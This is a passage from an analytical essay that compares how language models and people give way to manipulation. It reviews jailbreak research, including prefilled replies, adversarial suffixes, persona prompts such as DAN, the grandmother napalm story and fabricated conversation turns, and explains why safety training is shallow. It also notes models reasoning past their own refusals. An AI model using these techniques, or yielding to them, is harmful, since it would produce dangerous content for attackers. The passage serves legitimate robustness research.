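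Other results support his claim that skill at reasoning doesn't bring an ability to weigh norms. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) compared models before and after they were trained to reason on harmless material such as maths and code. The success rate of a set of harmful requests rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that the smallest model in each family was best at resisting an attack that inserts a harmful question into the model's reasoning after the user has asked a harmless one.

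Newer models give Millière's argument less support. In the follow-up study by Meincke and colleagues, persuasion was less effective on the three reasoning models than on GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before it answers. But the newer models also differ from GPT-4o mini in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The replays of delusional conversations came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, and in those, GPT-5.4 did not do clearly better when set to reason at length.

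Deliberative alignment is a better test of the diagnosis. This OpenAI method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Millière calls it promising and reports that it reduced both harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests in OpenAI's o1. A stronger disposition to refuse would have led o1 to refuse more legitimate requests, so it had probably become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. On one benchmark, 28% of the most effective attacks still succeeded against o1.

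### Harm that the model doesn't recognise

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two causes of failure that researchers still cite. One, competing objectives, is close to Millière's explanation. For example, an attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an eager phrase such as "Absolutely!". The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions.

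The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns safety from much less text than it learns language from, so it may understand requests that its safety training never covered, such as those in Zulu or in a cipher. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for this from attacks that a model resists separately but not in combination. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are insufficiently understood.

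Mismatched generalisation could mean that the model doesn't detect the harm, or that it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. The first case doesn't test the model's values. Zhao and colleagues provide a rough measure of how often each case occurs. They separated a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal in three small open models, then used the harmfulness signal to classify requests that the models had answered. The table shows how often it marked these requests as harmful.

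| What the model answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with an adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Request inside a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain harmful request | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Failed recognition therefore explains almost none of the successful suffix attacks, but between a quarter and three-fifths of the successful persuasion attacks. The signal is imperfect, since on Llama 3 it also marked as harmful about a fifth of a set of harmless requests that had been wrongly refused. A model can also have a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones without understanding what would happen to anyone.

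The reasoning models provide more direct evidence because they write out their assessment of a request. *Self-Jailbreaking* is named after cases in which a model reasons its way past its own refusal. These cases made up 20% to 60% of failures, depending on the model, and in more than 85% of them the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models therefore recognised the harm in at least a sixth of their failures, and some did so in perhaps half.

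A model can also recognise that a request would normally be harmful but believe a story that makes it acceptable. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on an alignment forum, argues that jailbroken models know they are doing wrong. One commenter responds with a well-known jailbreak in which the user asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe and repeating it would do little further harm, so on this view the model is gullible but its moral judgement is sound.

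Millière objects that models can easily tell that the grandmother story is odd when asked. This objection isn't strong, because recognizing that a story is implausible is a different ability from thinking to question it. Victims of confidence tricks would often say the story was odd too if a friend asked in time. His debate example is a harder case for the commenter because it contains no lie that the model needs to believe.

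### The first few words of a reply

Recognising that a request is harmful doesn't help if the model can't act on that once it has begun answering. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply. The safety-trained Llama 2 7B began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies. When the researchers compared the two versions token by token on harmful answers, they found the large differences at the start.

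This would explain where the small chance of success in the reset explanation comes from. Let q be the chance that a reply opens without a refusal, and c the chance that a reply with such an opening turns out to be harmful. The chance of success on one attempt is then

p = q · c

Shallow training lowers q but leaves c high. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 produced a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

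Suppose that q is 1% and c is 50%. A single plain request then succeeds 0.5% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds 39% of the time. But an attacker who can dictate the opening words makes q almost 1, and half of all first attempts succeed. Adversarial suffixes work in a similar way, since the search looks for strings that make an agreeing opening likely. The same weakness therefore appears to depend on resets under one attack and not under another. (The calculation is rough, because a reply that happens to avoid a refusal may be less likely to turn harmful than one that starts with part of a harmful answer.)

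To test whether shallowness causes these failures, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer could break off and turn into a refusal. When the attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of the answer, the success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Varying the sampling settings produced harmful answers to 54.9% of requests before this training and 11.3% after it. On the same requests, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%, so suffixes must do more than get the model past its opening words.

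Shallow training also makes refusals easy to remove. Training Llama 2 to summarise chats, a harmless task, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate reached only 3.2% when the training kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their old values. Some of the rise that *Self-Jailbreaking* found after reasoning training may have the same cause, which would make it weaker evidence for Millière. Zhao and colleagues found that training on up to 400 harmful examples made models accept harmful requests but hardly changed their harmfulness signal.

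Ordinary training seems to change only the opening of a response because it rarely covers what should follow a harmful beginning. People rarely write example responses that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom produces the harmful beginnings that further training would penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) trace the problem to a learning signal that is strong for early tokens and weak for later ones.

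Other training methods can affect later tokens in a response. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. It still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but its source for that description is the 2024 work. Token-by-token comparison requires access to a model both with and without its safety training, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models.

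Some evidence suggests that a model can recognize harm later in a reply without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer continues. This recognition shows clearly only when researchers insert the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, as if the model were about to start a new reply. The finding fits shallow training better than a failure to recognize harm.

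However, some of the harmful answers that Franco got from Fable 5.1 opened with a refusal. If safety depended mainly on how a reply opens, those answers should have stayed safe.

### What the Wolf theorem proves

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical argument that a suitable prompt can bring out behaviour that training has made rare. They treat a model's probabilities for text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

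P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that:

- α, the weight of the bad component before any prompt, is above zero.
- The average score of the bad component's next sentence is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average log ratio above β.

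Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model's next sentence below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The proof builds it from the bad component's own text. Each sentence adds at least β on average to the log odds that the bad component is speaking, so after enough of them it dominates. The argument resembles the evidence account of many-shot prompting, except that later sentences count as much as earlier ones.

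Making the bad component rare is a weak defence because the prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If α is two in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, three sentences are enough. An operator could generate n replies and send only the best-behaved one, but this adds only (log n)/β to the required length, or about half a sentence for a hundred replies. Conversation protects the model somewhat better, because the model's own good replies become evidence for the good component and the attacker needs more text to outweigh them.

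The theorem shows that a prompt can bring the model down only to the bad component's level, so if that component's sentences average −0.3, the guarantee stops near −0.3. It also covers only the next sentence, not a long set of instructions. People often overstate the theorem, which doesn't prove that a prompt can make any possible output nearly certain. A commenter on the jailbreaking post claimed that the probability could rise arbitrarily close to 1, but retracted this after rereading the paper.

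The assumptions also exclude some models that can still produce harmful text. For example, a model might produce a harmful sentence once in a million, whatever came before. No prompt could raise that rate, so an attacker could only keep trying, as in the reset explanation. The theorem applies if bad behaviour persists once it has started, which is an assumption about real models that the proof does not establish.

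Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 13B, using a copy trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad component. About three sentences written by the copy were enough to shift the original model. Disagreeableness is much less harmful than giving out weapons recipes, but the experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need the real component. Anil and colleagues similarly used a model without harmlessness training to write their demonstrations.

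Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version without safety training. If so, safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, and log 1/α would have to grow fivefold to keep the required prompt from getting shorter. They leave this as a conjecture.

Another commenter objects that the existence of a dangerous input doesn't make defence hopeless. Every password system has an input that opens it, and the system is secure because that input is hard to find. This is right in general, but a prompt of a few sentences that another model can write is easier to find than a good password.

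### Which character answers

The two components in the theorem could be two characters, and some people think that only characters have values. The commenter who retracted the claim about the theorem argues that a language model simulates many agents, each with its own preferences. Asking whether the model itself is aligned is then like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") jailbreak prompt tells the model that it is an AI without the usual limits. On this view, the assistant's values don't fail, because a different character answers. Leech similarly suggests that models may only simulate characters who have values.

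The post's author replies that the whole system has to be safe. If good values come easily to models, the helpful assistant must have those values and must also stay in control under attack. He takes jailbreaks as strong evidence that the assistant doesn't stay in control. He also takes them as weaker evidence that it lacks good values, because some jailbreaks work without changing the character. This seems right, since a model that becomes DAN on request acts against the values it shows by default, which makes those values fragile in the sense that matters here.

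The character view suggests a different comparison with people. An actor playing an arsonist would stop if the theatre caught fire, because the actor's own values remain active during the performance. In the two Llama models, the harmfulness signal stayed high when jailbreak templates succeeded. This suggests that something similar to the actor's values persists in a model, but it didn't prevent the models from answering.

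The best evidence for the view is that keeping models near their default position on the Assistant Axis prevented many but not all of the harmful answers to persona prompts. Persuasive messages, by contrast, often leave the assistant speaking in its usual voice.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in first-attempt failures.

| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
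|---|---|
| No ability to weigh norms | Models fail even when the story is true and they recognise the harm; training them to reason about norms helps, but general reasoning training doesn't |
| Failed recognition | The harmfulness signal is low in most successes, and pointing out the harm restores the refusal |
| Shallow training | Success depends mainly on the first words of the reply, and training models to recover partway through protects them |
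| A persistent bad component | Success rises steeply with the amount of contrary text in one prompt, but little with repeated short requests |
| A change of character | After a successful attack, the model also behaves badly on unrelated questions |

The last of these patterns has appeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro after a few examples of reckless financial advice, but not in GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Asking an unrelated question after each successful persuasive message would test whether persuasion changes the character too. A normal answer would make it more likely that the model had only made a mistake about the one request.

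A single failure can have more than one explanation. A persuasive story might keep the model from detecting the harm at first, and shallow training might then keep it from stopping once its own answer has made the harm obvious.

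## How far people yield on a single exposure

Millière claims that people are far more resilient than models, but testing this requires first-attempt rates for people as well. Psychologists have many such rates, because experiments that rely on deception usually test each volunteer once. The researchers then explain the deception, so the volunteer can't be deceived the same way again. The rates are often high, but what people yielded on is rarely comparable to a request for malware.

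### Milgram's obedience experiments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. Each volunteer acted as a teacher and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks grew stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice in another room and received no shocks. When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue.

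At 150 volts, the teacher first heard the learner protest and demand to be released. According to Medical Xpress (2008), 82.5% of the teachers went past that point, and 79% of those continued to the end. So about 65% of all the teachers obeyed completely.

Each session counts as one attempt, but it contained many small steps, with each shock only slightly stronger than the last. This resembles the commitment technique that worked so well on newer models. When a teacher refused, the experimenter could try again, as an attacker can within a single chat. He had a script of four prods, but *Meta-Milgram*, a 2014 synthesis of the experiments, notes that he often went beyond them on the tape recordings.

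The 65% also comes from one of the versions of the experiment that produced more obedience. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* points out that Milgram ran 24 conditions, and that a clear majority gave all the shocks in only some of them. He had also searched for an effective procedure before he counted any participants. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, cites archival research suggesting that Milgram carefully revised the procedure to get high rates of compliance. Earlier volunteers therefore served as surrogates for later ones. His search must have been tiny compared with the one behind an adversarial suffix, because every trial needed a new person.

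Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in a 2009 study. He stopped everyone at 150 volts, when 70% of his volunteers were about to go further. If 79% of those had continued to the end, as in Milgram's data, 55% of all the volunteers would have reached 450 volts. Burger calls this kind of estimate reasonable in his account for the Association for Psychological Science, but it assumes that people who pass 150 volts today are as likely to continue as those in the 1960s.

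The difference between 70% and 82.5% was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that obedience had not changed. With about 40 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a fall of 30 percentage points. Burger had also screened out volunteers who might react badly. This could have removed people especially upset by another person's pain or people especially easy to intimidate, so its effect on obedience is unclear.

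### What the teachers believed

A volunteer in Milgram's experiments who thought the shocks were fake did nothing wrong by continuing. Lönnqvist reports that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real, and *Meta-Milgram* adds that, judging by Milgram's own notes, some conditions were hard to take seriously.

Doubts probably can't explain all of the obedience. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, about 56% of the volunteers said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. If the same share believed it in the version where 65% obeyed, then at least 21% of the volunteers fully believed in the shocks and still went to 450 volts, even if every doubter obeyed. The true share may be higher, since people who had obeyed had a reason to claim afterwards that they hadn't believed in the shocks.

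It is less clear that these people's values gave way. Some psychologists think the teachers obeyed because openly defying an authority is embarrassing, and others think they kept going because they had already started. Many were visibly distressed, which suggests that they still cared about the learner. They resemble the models that failed to refuse even though their harmfulness signal stayed high.

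Lönnqvist also describes post-session interviews in which the interviewer kept pressing volunteers until they said they had been obeying the experimenter. The volunteers' explanations are therefore poor evidence of why they continued.

### Nurses and an unknown doctor

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested deference outside the laboratory in 1966. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 on-duty hospital nurses and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The nurses didn't know him, hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone, and the label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. All but one set out to give the pills, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them.

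The nurses' case is closer to a single message than Milgram's sessions were, because one short call was enough to get them to comply. It also resembles the prompt injections that succeed when a model treats a planted instruction as if it came from its user. Most of the nurses probably still cared about the patient and trusted a doctor to know the right dose.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a variation of Hofling's study in 1977 that used a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. Hofling's 95% therefore depended on the drug being unfamiliar and on each nurse deciding alone. A model usually answers alone too, unless its developer adds a second system to check its answers.

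### Phishing

Phishing experiments measure how often people yield to a first attempt in everyday life. In a 2007 experiment at Indiana University, Tom Jagatic and colleagues emailed students a link to a page that asked for their university password. When the email seemed to come from a stranger at the university, 16% entered it, compared with 72% when it seemed to come from a friend whose name the researchers had found on social networks.

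The wording of the email matters just as much. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten different simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. About 2% clicked on a link to update their email password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. An organisation that tested its staff with only one of these emails would badly misjudge how easy they were to fool.

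About 10% of the staff clicked on a link in the first month, and more than half had clicked at least once by the eighth. They could remember the earlier emails, and many had received training after a mistake, but the training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points. Memory therefore protected them much less than the reset explanation implies, probably because an email about holidays doesn't remind people of one about passwords. An attacker who changes the story gets some of the benefit of a reset without erasing the target's memory.

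A person who clicks on such a link is mistaken about who sent it. The results show how often a stranger can deceive people, but they are very weak evidence of how firmly people hold their values.

Repeated tests can also make people look weaker than they are. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after a group of accomplices had all given an obviously wrong answer. Lönnqvist points out that about 75% of the volunteers went along with the group at least once, but that volunteers overall did so on only about 32% of the trials where the group was wrong. If everyone had had the same 32% chance of conforming on each of those 12 trials, 99% would have conformed at least once. As with the models, a large minority never gave in, and others gave in repeatedly.

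### Defending an answer one never gave

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found that people often don't realize that they never gave the answers attributed to them. This weakens one objection that a defender of the reset explanation could make to the many-shot results, which is that a person would know she had never given those answers.

Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. When a volunteer turned the page, a hidden slip of paper came off, leaving reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly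 agreed that it should be permitted.

The researchers then reversed two of each volunteer's ratings and asked the volunteer to read out and explain three ratings, including the reversed two. Volunteers corrected slightly under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of volunteers accepted at least one reversal. According to three raters who didn't know the volunteers' original views, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. Volunteers accepted 31% of the reversals even when the original rating was at the end of the scale.

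Each reversal succeeded about 53% of the time, so if the two attempts on each person were independent, at least one should have succeeded for 78% of people. But the researchers discarded 49 of the 320 reversals, mostly because the volunteer had given a neutral rating that a reversal couldn't change. If those came from 49 different people, the prediction falls to about 70%, almost exactly the observed rate. So catching one reversal doesn't seem to have made people much better at catching the other. Hardly anyone suspected a trick. People who noticed a wrong answer usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

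This is the closest human parallel to fabricated turns, and the reset explanation does not easily account for it. The participants had no memory reset and had given their real answers only minutes earlier, yet about half the time they accepted a forged answer and gave reasons for it.

But the answers they accepted were fairly mild, since reasonable people disagree about the statements and defending a survey answer harms nobody. Some volunteers may also have gone along with the reversed answers out of politeness, although Hall and colleagues think this unlikely because people seemed surprised when they learned of the trick. An experiment that presented the reversed answers as someone else's would show how much of the effect depended on people believing the answers were their own. Liu and colleagues made that comparison for models, and the relabelling removed nearly all of the effect in Grok.

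Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. In the original experiment, described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then received the photograph they had rejected. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in such experiments also show more liking for the rejected option immediately afterwards. A forged record can therefore change a preference as well as a belief about the past, at least for a few seconds and for something as unimportant as a photograph.

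### Remembering a crime that never happened

In a 2015 study, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter tried to convince students that they had committed a crime as teenagers. They asked the students' parents about real events. An interviewer then falsely told each student that the parents had also described a theft or an assault that led to contact with the police. The interviewer mixed in true details, said that most people could remember such things if they tried, and asked the student to picture the event. After three interviews about a week apart, the researchers classified 21 of 30 students (70%) as having a false memory of the crime.

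Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek reanalysed the study in 2018. They argued that many of the students had accepted that the crime took place, or speculated about how it might have happened, without remembering it. Using a stricter coding scheme from earlier research, they put the rate of false memories at 26% to 30%. Shaw defended the original coding in a reply.

False beliefs matter as much as false memories for the comparison with fabricated turns, because a model can treat forged replies as its own without remembering writing them. If we count both, the result still suggests that most of the students came to accept a false account of what they had done.

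This isn't a first-attempt rate, though, because it was measured over three long interviews. The students remembered each interview, and the method included having them think about the supposed crime between sessions. Resetting their memories would have made the interviewer's job harder. The study also doesn't test whether accepting a criminal past makes people behave worse, as Claude 2.0 and Grok did after harmful demonstrations.

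### An adversary trained on earlier players

A program can also develop attacks on people by using a surrogate model. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict the choices of people who had already played a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network, and used the adversary on new people.

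In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary, a network that had learned from 484 earlier players, had to make new players prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. It did this mainly by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. Each played only once, with no reset.

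To choose among versions of the adversary, the researchers compared 18 combinations of settings at nine stages of training, running 2,000 simulated games for each version. This selection alone took 324,000 games, similar to the number of candidates in a search for one suffix. No person could have played that many games, so the researchers needed a surrogate.

In simulation, the adversary got a network trained on human choices to pick the target option 76.4% of the time. Measured from the 50% baseline, about three-quarters of that effect carried over to real people. An adversary built to beat a standard learning algorithm reached only 58.1% against the same network. As with suffixes, success depended on having a surrogate that shared the weakness being exploited. People are apparently similar enough that an adversary trained on a model of some of them works on others.

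The effect was smaller in a second game, where players had to press a key for one shape but not another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the current player's responses. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game came closest to a social situation. In each of ten rounds, a player could invest money with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings learned to return a lot at first and then less and less, a pattern that con artists also use. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. Another adversary, trained to make the outcome fair, used the same kind of influence to narrow the gap between the players' earnings.

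None of these games required anyone to act against a moral value. Players chose between squares, lost concentration or trusted a partner who had been generous so far. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed such data and found that the adversary in the first game mainly changed how people responded to choices that earned nothing. Some people were more susceptible than others, and how they normally played partly predicted how susceptible they were.

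Suffixes are perhaps closer to altered images than to games, though altered images cause errors in perception, not in values. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), researchers altered pictures to mislead image classifiers, then briefly showed the pictures to people. Their mistakes tended towards the answer the researchers had chosen, so the alterations did more than make the pictures unclear. But *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that human vision has no known adversarial examples in the proper sense, only pictures that are hard, ambiguous or illusory. The two positions are partly compatible, since people in the experiment had very little time to look.

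### AI systems as persuaders

Researchers have tested how people respond to persuasion, which needs no forged past or hidden mechanism, using the same sort of messages that users send to models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes in a text chat with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

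| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

These are average movements along a scale, so they don't mean that 13% of people gave in. Among people who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. This is the closest thing to a success rate, but some of those near the middle of the scale would probably have crossed the midpoint anyway.

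People could have several of these chats on different issues, but the AI models were also more persuasive in each person's first one. In the fourth experiment, each person could have only one chat. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

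Both the AI models and the human persuaders benefited from earlier attempts on other people, which the single-exposure results don't show. The AI models followed a strategy of providing information, which had worked best on people in earlier research, and the donation prompt came from another such study. The human persuaders came from a tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade 2,634 others, and only about the top tenth went on to the main experiment. On average, the selected persuaders shifted people by 2.5 points more than randomly chosen persuaders did.

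The AI models' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very poor at noticing when a persuader was making things up. So much of the change was probably in people's beliefs about the facts, although the experiment can't separate these from their values. Changing one's mind about a policy after hearing new arguments is often reasonable, and giving more money to a children's charity would not normally count as corruption.

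People drifted most of the way back to their earlier views without any reset. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people 12 tasks each, some with neutral advice from a model and some with advice that appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or moral duty. Appeals to authority had the largest effect, with a score of 0.58 on an index of vulnerability, compared with 0.22 for neutral advice. A week later, an index of persistence was 0.61 for authority and 0.32 for neutral advice.

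These figures are hard to compare with results from models. The first index combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so it doesn't show how often people followed the advice. Each person also saw several kinds of manipulation, which makes any effect a week later difficult to attribute to one of them. Neutral advice shouldn't leave much to persist, so the 0.32 suggests that the second index partly measures something else. Asif and colleagues also give an effect size of 0.41 for the difference between the kinds of advice, but their test result implies about 0.19.

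### What researchers may not test

Franco could send thousands of harmful requests to Anthropic's models, but no researcher could ethically try to talk thousands of people into real crimes. Although the only person Milgram's study put under real stress was the volunteer, it is now a standard example of unethical research, as *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes. In a comment on Burger's study, Elms (2009) writes that ethics boards had discouraged or prevented other researchers from repeating Milgram's work, and that Burger's was the first close replication published in the United States in decades.

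These limits require researchers to use mild requests, such as defending a survey answer or giving away a pound, and people may yield on these far more readily than on anything serious. But the limits also require researchers to stop early, exclude vulnerable people and avoid severe pressure, which probably makes the remaining volunteers look steadier than people in general. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

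Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had volunteers give shocks to a computer-generated character because they considered direct studies like Milgram's ethically impossible. The volunteers knew the character wasn't real, so someone who shocked it to the end may have felt uncomfortable but hadn't shown any willingness to hurt a person. Tests of models have a similar weakness when the model can tell that the situation is artificial, though researchers can make those requests as harmful as they like.

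## Designing attempt-matched comparisons of people and models

An attempt-matched comparison would give people and models the same task and the same number of attempts, from attackers who had done the same amount of prior search. Researchers have come closest to this by showing people and AI agents the same deceptive web pages. The click rate on a phishing email and the success rate of a jailbreak measure different things, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much steadier people are than models. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

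### People and agents on the same web pages

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into something they didn't intend, such as buying a warranty the website has pre-selected. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) used AI models to build 600 web tasks, each with a dark pattern. They gave the same instructions to several agents (models that operate a browser) and to 200 people, without telling the people about the dark patterns. Each agent did every task ten times, and the results are averages, not the best of ten, so retries can't explain a difference between agents and people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, neither people nor agents took the unwanted action.

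In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 29 people and five agents, adding dark patterns to 55 live websites. The table shows how often people and agents fell for these patterns.

| Study and type of dark pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, all built tasks | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, costs or items slipped into a purchase | 54.5% | 50.0% to 86.2% |
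| Cuvin and colleagues, signs of popularity | 17.7% | 60.0% to 94.1% |
| Guo and colleagues, all tasks | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, preselected options | 55.9% | 63.3% to 86.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, signs of popularity | 9.1% | 6.1% to 7.4% |

People did about equally badly in both studies, so the disagreement is almost entirely about agents. It is largest for signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, which fooled GPT-5 88.6% of the time in one study and 6.7% in the other. The tasks may explain the gap. One of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks was to buy the best air fryer, where popularity can seem like evidence of quality. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the false claim promoted a free trial that the user hadn't asked for.

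Guo and colleagues detected no difference between people and agents (p = 0.18). But with only about 300 attempts by people and 300 by each agent, the margin of error on a difference is 7 or 8 percentage points, so the worst agent could be ten points worse than people.

Neither study measured only people's first attempts. Each person did 10 to 20 tasks in Guo and colleagues' study and an average of eight in Cuvin and colleagues', so people could grow warier from one task to the next, while the agents started afresh each time. Counting only each person's first task would fix this, but it would leave Guo and colleagues' study with only 29 human attempts.

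Cuvin and colleagues report the share of built tasks completed and the share in which the dark pattern worked. The two shares add up to less than 100% for every agent but to 112% for people, so in at least 12% of attempts a person fell for the dark pattern and still completed the task. People may be better at finishing an errand after a mistake, or the researchers may have scored the two groups differently.

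An agent that leaves a warranty in the basket has usually misread the page, which is poor evidence about its values. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, provide better evidence because they also read the agents' reasoning. Agents often failed to notice the manipulation, but some noticed it and carried on because they put finishing the task first. When people gave in, it was more because of habit and mental shortcuts. However, the researchers compared people only with the agent that had done best in an earlier round, which favours the models.

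People and models can also have similar averages but different weaknesses. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared how people and models judged single persuasive arguments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with people was only 0.08 to 0.18. Novel content and assertive language swayed people more, while models gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. The same message may therefore not be equally persuasive to both.

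### What has to be equal

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Attempts per target | Every scored message or conversation, including those the attacker gave up on |
| Feedback between attempts | Whether the attacker sees nothing, the reply, or a score |
| Prior search on similar targets | How many versions the attacker tried, on whom, and with what feedback |
| Length of exposure | Words, turns and minutes |
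| What the target knows about the speaker | What the researchers told it, and whether it suspected a test |
| Cost of giving way | What the target loses, and what anyone else loses |

Attempts are the easiest of these to count, and changing how many are allowed can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tried two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. Repeatedly rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and wrapping it in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack could draw only one. When the researchers allowed each attack five responses per request, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. They had also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

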